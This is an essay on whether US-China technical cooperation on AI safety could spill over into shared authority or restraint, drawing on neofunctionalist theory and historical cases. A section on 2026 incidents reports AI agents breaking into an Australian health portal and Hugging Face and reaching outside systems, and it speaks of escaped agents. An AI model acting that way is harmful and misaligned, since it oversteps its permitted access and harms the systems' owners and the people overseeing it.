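Near-equality can make rivalry worse. In Grieco's formula, it should reduce the gap between the partners' gains, because equal limits would hold both back by about the same amount. But it may also raise *k*, their sensitivity to that gap, since a small gain can decide which of two nearly equal rivals is ahead. The same gain would hardly matter if one country were ten times as powerful as the other.

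Equality does not guarantee peace either. Powell (1996) later argued that the risk of war depends on the disparity between the distribution of power and the division of benefits. Suppose that a rising state has 30 per cent of what is in dispute. It could expect to win 50 per cent by fighting, but with losses equivalent to 10 per cent. It would expect a net 40 per cent from war, so it has a reason to threaten one. If it already had 45 per cent, it would not. Two equal states can therefore be at peace only if their agreements reflect their equality. A settlement that dates from a time when one was much weaker may be dangerous, and many Chinese leaders see Taiwan's separation from the mainland as such a settlement.

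Rough equality may still help rivals agree on limits. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to freeze their numbers of long-range missile launchers in 1972, after the Soviet Union had caught up. The freeze left the Soviet Union with more launchers, while the United States kept its lead in warheads and bombers, which the agreement did not limit. Congress then asked for equal levels in any later treaty, and in 1974 the two governments agreed in principle on the same ceiling for both. Both the unequal freeze and the equal ceiling were probably easier to accept because neither side had to give up a large overall lead. If Chinese developers caught up in AI, a common ceiling might likewise become more attractive to Washington. But the two governments would keep full control of their own programmes under such a bargain. It would not need spillover, and equality would not have created any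 demand for a joint authority.

Security is therefore the condition that the United States and China are furthest from meeting. They could create a joint staff within a year, but nobody can negotiate away the possibility of war over Taiwan that quickly. While that possibility remains, each has good reason to worry about the other's progress in AI and to keep inspectors away from its most capable systems. Their similar size might help them agree on equal limits one day, but it gives them very little reason to share authority over AI.

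## What happened when adversaries cooperated on technical matters

Governments that distrust one another have often begun with technical cooperation in the hope that political agreement would follow. France and West Germany went on to share a good deal of authority. The Soviet Union and the Western democracies did not, despite decades as fellow members of the International Labour Organization (ILO). China and Taiwan signed 23 agreements between 2008 and 2015, but Beijing cut off official contact in 2016. North and South Korea ran a joint industrial zone for eleven years before both abandoned it that same year. If neofunctionalists are right about background conditions, those conditions should have been much better between France and West Germany than in the other three cases.

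### France and West Germany after 1950

The strongest evidence that former enemies can integrate comes from France and Germany. They fought three wars between 1870 and 1945, but by 1958 France and West Germany belonged to three supranational communities with a common court.

Almost every condition for spillover held between France and West Germany. Both countries had independent unions and business associations, and French steelworks needed coke from the Ruhr, West Germany's main coalfield. Christian Democrats were prominent in both governments. Robert Schuman, the French foreign minister who announced the coal and steel plan in May 1950, had studied at German universities and could talk to Konrad Adenauer, the West German chancellor, in German. Communists and Gaullists in France and Social Democrats in West Germany opposed the plan, but they fought it in parliament.

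However, West Germany in 1950 was hardly a rival. It had no army, and the occupying powers did not let it have a foreign ministry until March 1951. They capped its steel output at 11.1 million tonnes a year, and an international authority decided how much of the Ruhr's coal and steel it had to export. American troops protected France against any German revival as well as against the Soviet Union. French leaders feared what Germany might become after Britain and the United States lifted their controls on it. In the autumn of 1949, the American secretary of state, Dean Acheson, had urged Schuman to take the lead in dealing with Germany.

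French and German steelmakers had tried to cooperate before, without an occupation or American protection. In 1926, firms from Germany, France, Belgium, Luxembourg and the Saar formed a cartel that set production quotas and fined members who exceeded them. Germany was then a democracy with powerful business associations, and its foreign minister shared that year's Nobel Peace Prize with his French counterpart. But German firms kept exceeding their quotas and resented the fines, and the cartel had collapsed by 1931. The depression would have strained any such scheme, but the episode suggests that free interest groups and a shared industry were not enough to sustain cooperation while each country had to worry about the other's army.

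After the war, France attached the Saar, a coal-producing German region, to its own economy. In October 1955, about two-thirds of the Saar's voters rejected a plan to put it under European supervision. France accepted the result, and the Saar joined West Germany in 1957.

The British historian Alan Milward thought that national interests explained the outcome better than neofunctionalism did. In *The Reconstruction of Western Europe* (1984), he argued that Schuman's plan was a way to save France's industrial modernisation programme, which depended on German coke. He extended the argument in *The European Rescue of the Nation-State* (1992), saying that integration had made the states involved stronger. Governments had promised their voters jobs, welfare and decent farm incomes, he wrote, and they gave up authority only where this helped them keep those promises. Belgium, for example, kept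 unprofitable mines open for years with the help of a levy on German and Dutch coal.

Milward is more convincing than Haas on the founding of the Community, which neofunctionalists admit they cannot explain. But Milward's account also relies on pluralism, because governments kept their promises to farmers and miners who could organise and vote against them. His argument suggests asking whether the American or Chinese government has promised its people something that it can deliver only by limiting AI jointly. Xi's promise to keep AI under human control might qualify, if he came to believe that China could not fulfil it without the United States.

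German reunification in 1990 was in some ways a harder test than 1950, because Germany was now fully sovereign and much larger than France. Ruggie and colleagues point out that the prospect of a larger Germany made it more urgent to bind the country to its neighbours, and in 1991 their governments agreed at Maastricht to create a common currency. American realists had expected the old rivalries to return. Fear of a partner led to more integration here, but France and Germany had by then spent forty years building the institutions that made it possible.

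### The Soviet Union in the International Labour Organization

The International Labour Organization (ILO) is a better guide to cooperation between countries whose political systems remain opposed. The victors of the First World War founded it in 1919 to set international standards for working conditions. Each member country sends two government delegates, one employer delegate and one worker delegate to the annual conference, and all four vote individually. Windmuller explains in *Soviet Employers in the ILO* that the founders assumed employers and workers would be independent of their governments, and did not foresee a member whose government controlled both.

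The Soviet Union joined the International Labour Organization (ILO) in 1934. Two years later, it sent an official who ran a department of its water transport ministry as its employer delegate. Shipowners from other countries protested that such appointments would give some governments too many votes. The ILO's staff took the Soviet side, reasoning that a state could be an employer like any other. In January 1938, a committee decided by 8 votes to 7 not to refer the question to the Permanent Court of International Justice. Windmuller thinks the governments on the committee did not want to offend a possible ally against Nazi Germany. The employers had also weakened their own case by voting for years to seat worker delegates controlled by Fascist Italy.

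The Soviet Union stopped taking part in 1937. When it returned in 1954, the dispute resumed much more angrily. Western employers again tried and failed to exclude the Soviet factory directors who came as employer delegates. Western unions had similar doubts about Soviet worker delegates, whose unions answered to the Communist Party. An AI organisation that gave seats to companies would face the same problem, because American delegates would soon ask whether anyone from a Chinese company could vote against Beijing.

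The ILO nevertheless kept producing standards. According to Maul's *The International Labour Organization* (2019), it adopted most of what it now calls its fundamental conventions between 1948 and 1958. Soviet delegates were on the defensive over forced labour and freedom of association but keen to discuss racial discrimination and women's rights, where they could embarrass Western governments. Each side could therefore support some of the same work for its own reasons, which is all Haas required of elites at the start.

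The Soviet Union agreed to an international labour standard but did not comply with it. According to the United Nations' *Convention (No. 87) Concerning Freedom of Association* (1956), it ratified that convention in August 1956, but its unions stayed under party control. In 1981 a committee of jurists working for the ILO advised it to change its labour laws. The Christian Science Monitor's *Moscow faces double embarrassment at ILO meeting in Geneva* reports that Lech Wałęsa, the leader of Poland's independent union Solidarity, came to that year's conference with the Polish delegation and held a separate press conference. The ILO could embarrass communist governments, which was useful to people like Wałęsa, but it could not overrule them.

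Haas's fullest statement of neofunctionalism, *Beyond the nation state* (1964), was a study of the ILO. Ruggie and three colleagues (2008) summarise his findings in their introduction to a reissue of the book. The ILO had developed a meaningful body of labour law, but it remained constrained by the politics of its member governments. Its officials had little room for creative leadership because workers, employers and governments did not share a set of aims and could agree on little beyond neutral technical services. Ruggie and colleagues add that Haas coded more than forty years of ILO conventions and found few of the effects he had predicted. Most of the global cooperation he studied stayed encapsulated, meaning that it did not spread beyond its original area.

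The ILO did take on new tasks. In 1951 it created a committee to hear complaints about violations of union rights, including complaints against governments that had not ratified the relevant conventions. Unions had pressed for stronger protection, so this comes fairly close to spillover, but the Soviet Union was not a member at the time. In 1969 the ILO launched the World Employment Programme, which advised poor countries on creating jobs. According to Maul, a small group of staff and outside economists ran the programme, mostly with money from a few governments, and Kenya's government quickly shelved the advice it received. The ILO was doing more work by then but had not gained much authority over its members.

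The ILO's technical success did not protect it from political disputes. The United States withdrew in 1977. Van Daele (2008), in *The International Labour Organization (ILO) in Past and Present Research*, lists several connected reasons, including the "erosion of tripartism", by which Washington partly meant the seating of delegates controlled by communist governments. The immediate causes were the ILO's condemnation of Israel and its admission of the Palestine Liberation Organization as an observer. The withdrawal cost the ILO a large part of its budget. Cox (1977), drawing on 25 years as an ILO official, judged in *Labor and hegemony* that the strategy of expanding the organization's technical tasks had been "almost totally irrelevant" to the quarrel. The United States returned in 1980, and the ILO outlasted the Soviet Union.

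### China and Taiwan, 2008–2016

Ma Ying-jeou became president of Taiwan in May 2008. He and the Chinese government agreed to settle easy questions before hard ones and economic questions before political ones. This was very close to what a neofunctionalist might have advised, and Beijing openly hoped the process would lead to unification.

Some conditions favoured spillover. About 40 per cent of Taiwan's exports went to mainland China and Hong Kong. Ma's Kuomintang and the Chinese Communist Party both accepted that there was one China, though the Kuomintang insisted that each side could define it differently. But only Taiwan had free interest groups, and by American estimates China had more than a thousand missiles within range of the island. *Grand Theories of Integration and the Challenges of Comparative Regionalism* (Börzel and Risse, 2019) lists China and Taiwan among the East Asian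 economies that depend heavily on one another but lack proper formal institutions to manage that dependence.

The governments of China and Taiwan did not recognise each other, so two nominally private bodies negotiated for them. They agreed on direct flights and shipping, food safety, joint crime-fighting and earthquake monitoring. In 2011, after the Fukushima disaster, they agreed to notify each other of nuclear accidents, much as the United States and China now plan to do with AI incidents. Mainland visitors to Taiwan rose from about 330,000 in 2008 to nearly 4.2 million in 2015.

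The Economic Cooperation Framework Agreement of June 2010 was the most important of the 23 agreements. China cut tariffs on 539 Taiwanese products, which accounted for about $13.8 billion in trade, while Taiwan cut tariffs on 267 Chinese products worth about $2.9 billion. The larger partner accepted the less favourable bargain, as Prussia had done in the *Zollverein*. The two sides also set up a joint committee to meet twice a year, but it consisted of their own representatives and had no independent powers. They planned from the start to reach further agreements on goods, services, investment and dispute settlement, so those agreements would not have been spillover in the strict sense.

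In June 2013 China and Taiwan signed the agreement on services, under which China would open 80 sectors and Taiwan 64. On 17 March 2014, a Kuomintang legislator took about thirty seconds to declare the committee review over. Students occupied Taiwan's legislature the next day and stayed for more than three weeks. A rally in their support drew 116,000 people by the police's count and half a million by the organisers'. Some protesters feared for small businesses, but many thought that economic dependence would give Beijing political control. The legislature's speaker promised that a law on supervising such agreements would come before any further review of this one, and Taiwan never ratified it.

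Pluralism helped to stop integration in this case, because Taiwan's democracy allowed students and civic groups to organise against the agreement. They opposed it partly because they expected economic ties to spill over into politics. Niemann and Schmitter had observed that governments may refuse a first step if they can see where it leads, and voters can evidently do the same. Even as contact increased, the share of people in Taiwan who called themselves only Taiwanese, rather than Chinese or both, rose from about 48 per cent in 2008 to 61 per cent in 2014, according to surveys by Taiwan's National Chengchi University.

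Xi and Ma met in Singapore in November 2015, and at the end of December the two sides opened a hotline between the heads of the agencies that manage their relations. The next month, Tsai Ing-wen won Taiwan's presidential election. Her party did not accept the one-China formula, and she took office in May 2016 without endorsing it. Beijing suspended official contact, and Taiwanese officials got no answer on the hotline, which had worked for less than five months. The 2010 trade agreement stayed in force, but in 2024 China withdrew its tariff cuts on 146 Taiwanese products.

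### North and South Korea and the Kaesong zone

Hardly any of the conditions held between the two Koreas. They had never signed a peace treaty after the war of 1950–53, they traded very little, and the North allowed no independent groups. But Kim Dae-jung, who became president of the South in 1998, believed contact would gradually make the North less hostile. Under his Sunshine Policy, the South tried to keep business separate from politics. South Korean tourists began visiting a mountain resort in the North in November 1998, and the leaders of the two Koreas met for the first time in June 2000. A special prosecutor later found that the Hyundai group had secretly sent the North about $500 million around the time of the summit, including $100 million on behalf of the South Korean government.

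The biggest project was an industrial zone at Kaesong, a few miles north of the border. South Korean firms brought money and machinery, and the North provided land and workers. The first products, kitchen pots, left the zone in December 2004. By 2015 about 125 firms employed some 54,000 North Koreans there, many of them sewing clothes. The zone produced goods worth $563 million that year. The minimum wage was about $74 a month. Firms paid wages in dollars to a North Korean agency, which passed on only part of the money. The two sides built only the first of three planned phases.

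Running factories across a fortified border created functional pressure. The South had to supply electricity and water, and the two governments needed rules on customs, taxes and the treatment of South Koreans detained by the North. Their armies had to agree on how people and lorries would cross the demilitarised zone. Economic cooperation therefore required some military cooperation, but only enough to keep the road open.

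The Kaesong zone was also surprisingly durable. In March 2010 an explosion sank a South Korean warship and killed 46 sailors. The South blamed a North Korean torpedo and banned almost all other trade with the North, but it kept the zone open. Its workforce grew from about 39,000 at the end of 2008 to 53,000 at the end of 2012.

In April 2013 North Korea withdrew all its workers from the Kaesong industrial zone during a dispute over sanctions and military exercises. The South Korean firms there pressed for a settlement, and in August the two governments agreed to reopen the zone. They promised to keep it running whatever the state of their relations and set up a joint committee with a permanent secretariat, though the secretariat had no authority over either government. This is the closest the two Koreas came to spillover, because the zone had failed for lack of protection from politics, the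 firms that depended on it complained, and the governments responded by strengthening its institutions.

The arrangement lasted less than three years. On 10 February 2016, after the North had tested a nuclear weapon and launched a long-range rocket, President Park Geun-hye of South Korea shut the Kaesong zone and said its revenue was paying for weapons. The South estimated that the North had received about $560 million from the zone in total. A panel that reviewed the decision under Park's successor found no solid evidence for her claim. The North responded to the closure by expelling the managers, seizing the factories and cutting the hotlines. The firms challenged the closure in South Korea's Constitutional Court and lost in 2022.

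Another round of summits in 2018 led to a liaison office at Kaesong and an agreement to keep military exercises and aircraft away from the border. The leaders negotiated these limits while the industrial zone was closed, so the limits did not result from economic cooperation. North Korea blew up the liaison office in June 2020, and both sides had abandoned the military agreement by June 2024. That October, North Korea blew up its sections of the roads and railways that had connected it to South Korea.

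### Missing conditions, elections and crises

| | France and West Germany, from 1950 | Soviet Union and the West in the ILO, from 1954 | China and Taiwan, 2008–16 | North and South Korea, 2000–16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free interest groups | In both | In the West only | In Taiwan only | In the South only |
| Compatible aims among leaders | Yes | On some labour standards | On trade, until 2016 | On Kaesong, with interruptions |
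| Joint body with its own powers | Yes | Independent staff, but standards bound only states that ratified them | No | No |
| Economic interdependence | High | Low | High | Low outside Kaesong |
| Confidence that neither would use force | Yes | No | No | No |
| What grew | Shared authority over much of the economy | Standards, expert reviews and advice | Travel, tariff cuts and technical agreements | One industrial zone and the services it needed |

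This pattern fits the theory, but a simpler explanation may be that technical cooperation between adversaries lasts until a hostile government takes office or a military crisis begins. Beijing broke off contact with Taiwan after an election there, and Seoul closed Kaesong after a nuclear test.

Changes of government cannot be the whole explanation. France had about twenty governments between 1946 and 1958. De Gaulle had opposed the Coal and Steel Community, but after he returned to power in 1958, France made the EEC's first tariff cuts on schedule. In Taiwan, the services agreement stalled while Ma and Xi were both in office. Kaesong kept growing after a conservative replaced South Korea's liberal president in 2008.

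Military crises also explain less than they seem to. Kaesong stayed open through three nuclear tests, the sinking of the warship and the shelling of a South Korean island. The fourth test explains why Park closed the zone when she did, but not why it had gained so little authority in the previous eleven years. The missing conditions explain that fairly well, because no North Korean firm or union could demand a larger role for the joint secretariat, and the secretariat was too weak to demand one. Crises are also not an entirely separate explanation, because countries that might attack each other are much more likely to have them.

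It is harder to say which missing condition mattered most, because in both the Taiwanese and Korean cases only one side had free interest groups, neither side could rule out an attack, and no joint body had powers of its own. Börzel and Risse give a reason not to give too much weight to trade or pluralism. They agree that interest groups are unlikely to mobilise for joint institutions under authoritarian rule, but their comparison of regions around the world found little relation between how much a region's states trade with one another and the formal authority of its organisations. West African states, for instance, trade little with one another and include both democracies and authoritarian governments, but they have delegated considerable authority to their regional organisation, at least on paper. Börzel and Risse attribute much of the demand for such bodies to fear that civil wars will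 spread and to rulers' desire for stability. Neighbours who fear the same disorder have a reason to pool authority, whereas South Korea mainly feared North Korea.

Four cases are far too few to settle whether the conditions matter, just as the neofunctionalists had too few regional unions to compare. Even if the conditions made no difference and one in five attempts by adversaries led to integration, three attempts would all fail about 51 per cent of the time (0.8³), so these three failures are weak evidence that the conditions matter.

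Haas derived the theory from the only successful case, so that case is not an independent test of it. Quieter cooperation between rivals may have lasted longer but attracted less attention than Kaesong or the Taiwanese protests. Ruggie explains that Haas had planned to cover the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization as well as the ILO in his book, but his young son developed bronchitis in Geneva and the family went home early. Food and farming might have divided communist and capitalist governments less than workers' rights did.

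The comparison with the United States and China is also loose. Beijing claims Taiwan as part of China, and each Korean state long claimed the whole peninsula, while Washington and Beijing recognise each other and neither claims the other's territory. That should make cooperation easier for them. But neither Kaesong nor the agreements with Taiwan required either side to hold back a technology it thought might decide a war. The Koreas' short-lived military agreement of 2018 is the closest any of these cases comes to such restraint, and it came from direct bargaining between leaders.

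## Whether missing conditions rule out restraint

North and South Korea agreed on military limits in 2018 while their joint industrial zone stood idle, so adversaries can sometimes accept restraint without any spillover. That is awkward for an argument about the United States and China that neofunctionalism seems to invite:

1. Spillover needs most of the background conditions.
2. The United States and China lack most of them on AI.
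3. So technical cooperation between them on AI safety will not spill over.
4. So it will not lead to restraint.

If spillover depends on these conditions and the two countries lack them, spillover will probably not happen. The conclusion can be no stronger than that, because Schmitter called his hypotheses probabilistic. Concluding that there will be no restraint either requires a further assumption, that technical cooperation can lead to restraint only through spillover. The neofunctionalists had no reason to defend this assumption, because they were explaining how states come to share authority.

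### Functional equivalents

Haas did not expect other regions to copy Western Europe. According to Ruggie and colleagues, he wrote in 1961 that any integration elsewhere would follow its own impulses and so would not reveal a universal law. He also allowed that other political systems could have functional equivalents, channels that serve the same function as free interest groups.

He was equally flexible about institutions. Ruggie and colleagues quote his view that a diplomatic body may further integration while a federal one may fail to, depending on how the people in it make decisions. If he is right, the AI dialogue could still lead to cooperation even though two governments run it. It probably won't if the delegates read out prepared positions. But if American and Chinese engineers spent a week with the same logs, working out why an AI agent broke into a bank's systems, they might agree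 that both countries need a rule on testing, and each group could then argue for that rule at home.

It is unclear how much such substitutes can achieve. *Three Neo-Functional Hypotheses About International Integration* (Schmitter 1969) treats the significance of different mixes of conditions as unresolved. Schmitter and Haas had seen the *técnicos* as a partial substitute, but LAFTA stalled despite them.

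Looking for equivalents also risks circularity, because scholars can call almost anything an equivalent once integration has happened, so it would be better to set a test in advance. A Chinese ministry or research institute might count as the equivalent of a free interest group if it could ask for more joint authority, keep asking after a refusal, and impose consequences on somebody for the refusal. Chinese agencies could probably ask for wider joint testing of AI, but it is hard to see how they could impose consequences on Xi for refusing.

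Functional equivalents therefore weaken, but do not refute, the claim that spillover needs most of the listed conditions. They are most plausible for pluralism and joint officials, and least plausible for security. Fear of nuclear war may deter an attack, but it does not persuade either government to let the other's inspectors into its best laboratories.

### Do the AI incidents of 2026 amount to a common danger?

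Haas expected groups of very different states to get stuck at minimal cooperation, but he thought a "sudden realization of common danger" could push them past it and start a supranational process.

The examples in the encyclopedia article by Haas and colleagues support only part of this. Haas wrote that members of the Organization of American States had agreed on joint action only against an obvious military danger from one of their own number. In October 1962, for instance, they backed the American naval blockade of Cuba. But he classed the organisation among those that stressed sovereignty and non-intervention. He also reported older writers' conclusion that leagues and alliances tended to disappear once the immediate danger had passed. According to Rosamond, Haas argued in his 1968 preface that the security pressures of the 1940s and 1950s were not enough to explain the institutions that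 Europeans chose.

Nuclear weapons are a precedent. Hanrieder, in the same encyclopedia article, thought that no form of interdependence was more fundamental than the possibility of a nuclear exchange that would destroy the whole international system. The United States and the Soviet Union lived with that possibility for decades. They negotiated limits on their weapons but never created a common authority over them. A shared danger may therefore be more likely to lead states to agreements than to shared institutions, which would make it a more promising route to restraint than to spillover.

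The AI incidents of 2026 were sudden. The Tribune's *In world’s 1st, AI agent hacks Australian health portal* reports that an agent developed by OpenAI got into the portal in June. Agents broke into the Hugging Face platform in mid-July, and nobody detected it for about a week. Anthropic, Google and Meta also disclosed that their agents had reached outside systems. Several American AI executives, including OpenAI's Sam Altman, called for a slowdown, partly because they feared devastating cyberattacks by uncontrolled agents.

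However, the damage was limited. OpenAI said the information its agent obtained in Australia included aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said there was no sign that the wider network was compromised. It was also not obvious that the United States and China shared the danger. The agents were American, and the two best-known targets were an American company and an Australian agency. A Chinese official could reasonably see the incidents as a failure of American companies, just as Bessent saw Chinese models as the main source of AI attacks.

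The incidents probably helped put the notification channel on the agenda in September. But Trump said that month that the United States would not slow down, and in November his administration tightened the chip controls. The incidents of 2026 were not a common danger if that means one that makes leaders put their rivalry second.

A serious near miss with AI might be enough to persuade American and Chinese leaders to accept restraint. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that deadly mistakes with military AI would keep happening "until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider". But the Cuban missile crisis ended without a war, and within a year the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed on a hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests. They did so because Kennedy and Khrushchev, the American and Soviet leaders, both believed they had come close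 to catastrophe.

A near miss could also make things worse, because an AI agent that escapes from a laboratory may look much like a state's cyberattack. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times, pointed out that it was unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. If Beijing concluded that Washington was lying, an accident would become one more reason to compete. The incident channel therefore matters even if it never takes on another task, since it may affect whether the two governments treat the next accident as a shared danger or as an attack.

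### Can cooperation create the conditions it lacks?

The claim that the two countries lack most of the conditions is about the present, and neofunctionalists never thought the conditions were fixed. Ruggie and colleagues summarise Haas's view that success in one round of cooperation can gradually change what the participants expect and create habits that support the next round. In Schmitter's model, a joint institution with broader tasks tends to have more active officials.

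Some of the missing conditions could plausibly change in this way. If a channel works, governments can hire joint staff for it. Officials who have received honest warnings from the other side may come to expect more, and companies that have to report incidents under similar rules may come to want the same changes. An AI dialogue is much less likely to settle the future of Taiwan or lead China to permit independent associations.

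Schmitter gives two reasons to doubt that early cooperation will achieve much. Governments are unlikely to propose new joint tasks in the first rounds, because they are insecure and distrust their partners. They can also withdraw easily at that stage, because they have invested little and few people depend on the scheme. He notes that one country's defection has typically been enough to stop an integration process. A scheme with only two members ends if either withdraws.

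So he expects governments to be most cautious before they have formed the habits that might reassure them. The six founders of the Coal and Steel Community avoided this problem by creating a strong institution at the outset. The United States and China have started with a channel that either could abandon with almost no loss, and it would have to survive several quarrels before it changed anyone's expectations.

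But Schmitter also says that his model is "a very poor predictor" of how integration movements begin and of what follows from their first rounds, when accidents matter most. The AI talks began in September 2026, so using neofunctionalism to forecast their failure means applying it at the stage where Schmitter, one of its main theorists, trusted it least. The low odds he gives to early spillover are still a reason to be pessimistic about the talks, but not to be certain that they will fail.

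### Why most joint schemes stop growing

Schmitter thought the usual outcome was encapsulation rather than spillover, even when governments trusted one another. Under his hypothesis of natural entropy, governments look for the arrangement that meets their minimum common aims, then seal it off from outside pressures as far as they can. He thought hundreds or even thousands of international bodies were encapsulated in this way, providing useful services without changing their member states.

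He described how a scheme stops expanding. The people it serves become satisfied and do not want to risk a reliable service for uncertain gains. Its small staff grow attached to their procedures, and outsiders get used to the scheme. It then stays as it is, even without opposition, because nobody proposes expanding it.

This could easily happen to the AI incident channel. Suppose it carries a dozen warnings a year, and both governments find them accurate. Washington learns something about Chinese AI, Beijing gets recognition as an equal partner, and neither sees a reason to reopen the arrangement. By Schmitter's reasoning, the channel's success would make it less likely to grow.

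In his model, partners push for expansion only when they are moderately dissatisfied, and rivals may tolerate little dissatisfaction before they withdraw. If American warnings kept arriving a week late and without logs, a friendly government might try to strengthen the channel by asking for a deadline and fuller records. Beijing might instead suspect that Washington was hiding something and stop sending its own warnings.

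Schmitter named several pressures that can force a scheme to change, and at least three of them could arise here. First, it is hard to keep one subject separate from related ones, as incident reports and testing rules show. Second, members may need a common policy toward outsiders. If American and Chinese companies had to report escaped agents and developers elsewhere did not, both governments might want the rule to apply more widely. Third, contact makes partners more sensitive to how well the other is doing, which Schmitter called "envy". Comparing safety tests would show each side how capable the other's models were. That could lead to further export controls as easily as to the demands for compensation that such comparisons might produce between Belgium and France.

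Cooperation so far fits Schmitter's idea of spill-around better than spillover. The two governments now have a Board of Trade, a Board of Investment, an AI dialogue and plans for an incident channel. In September they also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to CBS News. Each arrangement covers a separate subject, and both governments keep full control of all of them. Schmitter thought this kind of growth was especially easy because there are so many uncontroversial subjects. Such growth can continue for years without giving a joint body any power.

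### From an incident channel to military decisions

The Shenzhen understanding on military decisions is the best apparent counterexample. Bessent announced it eight weeks after Trump and Xi agreed on the incident channel, so cooperation seems to have moved from a technical matter to a central matter of high politics faster than any neofunctionalist would have predicted.

A channel for warnings about runaway agents may have a functional link to human control over retaliation. A warning is of little use if the other side's military systems respond to the agent's intrusion before anyone has read it. Somebody trying to make the channel work could well decide that it required such control.

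But there is no evidence that anyone reasoned this way. The channel still had no announced staff or remit just before the leaders met, so its work is very unlikely to have disappointed anyone. Schmitter would attribute a change in a joint organisation's role to functional pressure only if tension over its work had risen first. By that test, the Shenzhen understanding was not spillover. It also did not give the channel a new task or give anyone authority.

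The idea of human control predated the channel. Biden and Xi affirmed it for nuclear weapons in November 2024, after Washington had pressed Beijing for months to drop its resistance to nuclear arms talks, as Asia Financial reports. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) notes that the Chinese account of September's meeting echoed the 2024 statement by saying AI must stay under human control. The Shenzhen understanding was therefore probably based more on that statement than on anything the technical talks had produced.

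It was therefore an agreement between leaders, and "bargain" may be too strong a word, since neither side is known to have given anything up in return. Rosamond describes how Haas came to think that the Community's founders could proceed by small technical steps partly because no "dramatic actors" like de Gaulle were involved at the start. The United States and China both have leaders who make the important decisions themselves. That makes slow institutional growth harder, but it also means that two people can change policy quickly.

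If both sides kept to it, the understanding would be a small restraint, because it would limit how they deploy military AI. Its effect is doubtful so far. Frudd reports that on 30 September the US secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, had announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's use of AI and drones. Two bills that Senator Mark Kelly introduced in June would bind the United States more, since they aim to preserve human accountability in military uses of AI. Congress had not passed either, but if it did, the United States would have limited itself by law, without a treaty or a joint body.

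### Restraint without shared authority

Spillover and restraint can each happen without the other. A joint institution could use its new powers to speed up a technology. Euratom, which Haas counted among the results of spillover from coal and steel, was set up to promote nuclear industry. A joint US-Chinese AI laboratory with supranational powers might likewise build more capable systems than either country could alone.

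Restraint requires only that each government accept a limit on its own conduct. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted such limits several times, although hardly any of the neofunctionalists' conditions held between them. The Soviet Union had no free interest groups, the two countries traded little, and each had thousands of nuclear weapons aimed at the other.

The most thorough agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union was the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, under which they destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991. American and Soviet inspectors, working for their own governments, watched the destruction and kept a permanent post outside one missile factory in each country. A joint commission could discuss complaints but not impose a ruling. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile.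 Inspection can evidently be thorough without a supranational institution, though without one nobody could stop either party from leaving.

Technical cooperation can also contribute to a direct bargain. In the summer of 1958, experts from eight countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, met in Geneva to work out how to detect secret nuclear tests. They recommended an international control body with 160 to 170 stations on land and about ten on ships. This might have become a good case for neofunctionalists, but governments never built the system. They argued for years about how well it could detect underground explosions and how many inspections to allow. By early 1963, the Soviet Union would accept three inspections a year, while the United States wanted seven.

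That summer they settled the matter by leaving underground tests out of the Partial Test Ban Treaty. The treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each country could detect largely with its own instruments. The control body the experts proposed was never set up, but their work had helped to show which tests governments could ban without inspectors. The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout, but both countries carried out more tests after it than before.

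A simple calculation shows why this matters for the four-step argument. Let *s* be the chance that technical cooperation on AI spills over, *a* the chance of restraint if it does, and *b* the chance of restraint if it does not. The total chance of restraint is

*P* = *sa* + (1 − *s*)*b*.

Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of spillover (*s*) is 2 per cent, and that the chance of restraint is 50 per cent with spillover (*a*) and 10 per cent without it (*b*). The overall chance of restraint (*P*) is then 10.8 per cent. If the missing conditions made spillover impossible, *P* would fall only to 10 per cent. Someone pessimistic about spillover should therefore care mostly about the chance of restraint without it, and about whether technical cooperation can raise that chance, as the Geneva experts' work probably did for the test ban.

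This does not make restraint on AI likely. Direct bargains have their own conditions, and several are missing too. Satellites could count missile silos, but they cannot show what a data centre is training. Trump also wants to keep the American lead, and worry about relative gains can block a treaty as easily as it can block a joint institution.

Agreements that nobody can check are especially fragile. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspection system, and after signing it in 1972 the Soviet Union built the largest biological weapons programme in history. The Shenzhen understanding has no inspection system either, and it isn't written down.

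### What analysts expect, and what that means for design

Most analysts who commented on the talks in autumn 2026 expected little restraint. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former US National Security Council official, told a panel that September's limited results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow. According to VOA, he thinks any cooperation is complicated because China is behind the United States in AI but near enough to believe it can catch up. He still thought dialogue could help each government understand the risks and build some confidence.

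If McGuire is right, officials should design the channel to be useful on its own and judge it by the misunderstandings it prevents. They should not defend it as the first step toward a treaty, because people would then call it a failure when no treaty came. Kyle Chan's doubts about an AI arms control treaty are a similar reason to keep technical work separate from any grand bargain, since a useful exchange of warnings might otherwise have to wait for an agreement that is never reached.

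War on the Rocks reaches much the same conclusion from the history of the Cold War. It classes the new arrangements as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps to make rivals more transparent to each other and reduce the risk of accidental escalation. It says these measures would not restrain AI innovation or change the balance of power, and that they have no means of verification or enforcement. This is the most accurate description of what the two governments have agreed, and the easiest to defend in Washington, where opponents would attack anything that looked like a Chinese veto over American AI.

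Paul Triolo, the technology policy consultant, thinks the channel could stay useful in periods of tension, but that how long it lasts will depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. That favours short reports in an agreed format, handled by a few technical staff, with nothing about how a model works unless the other side needs it to stop the damage. But the better the channel protects secrets, the less the two sides will learn from it and the fewer reasons they will have to extend it. Schmitter would therefore probably expect a channel that Triolo considers durable to become encapsulated.

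That may be worth accepting, since the channel has to survive until somebody needs it. But it means that officials can't assume a durable channel will also grow into something larger. If they want both, they will need another way to learn from the incidents, such as a yearly meeting where engineers review old cases whose details are no longer sensitive.

Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution is more hopeful. She expected no major breakthrough in November, but told VOA that even a modest agreement could provide a foundation for future cooperation. Her view supports a different design from McGuire's, in which the two governments would set dates for reviewing the channel, record cases it handled badly, and let its staff propose changes. These provisions would let dissatisfied officials ask for improvements before giving up on the channel, but they might also alarm people who feared where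 the channel was leading.

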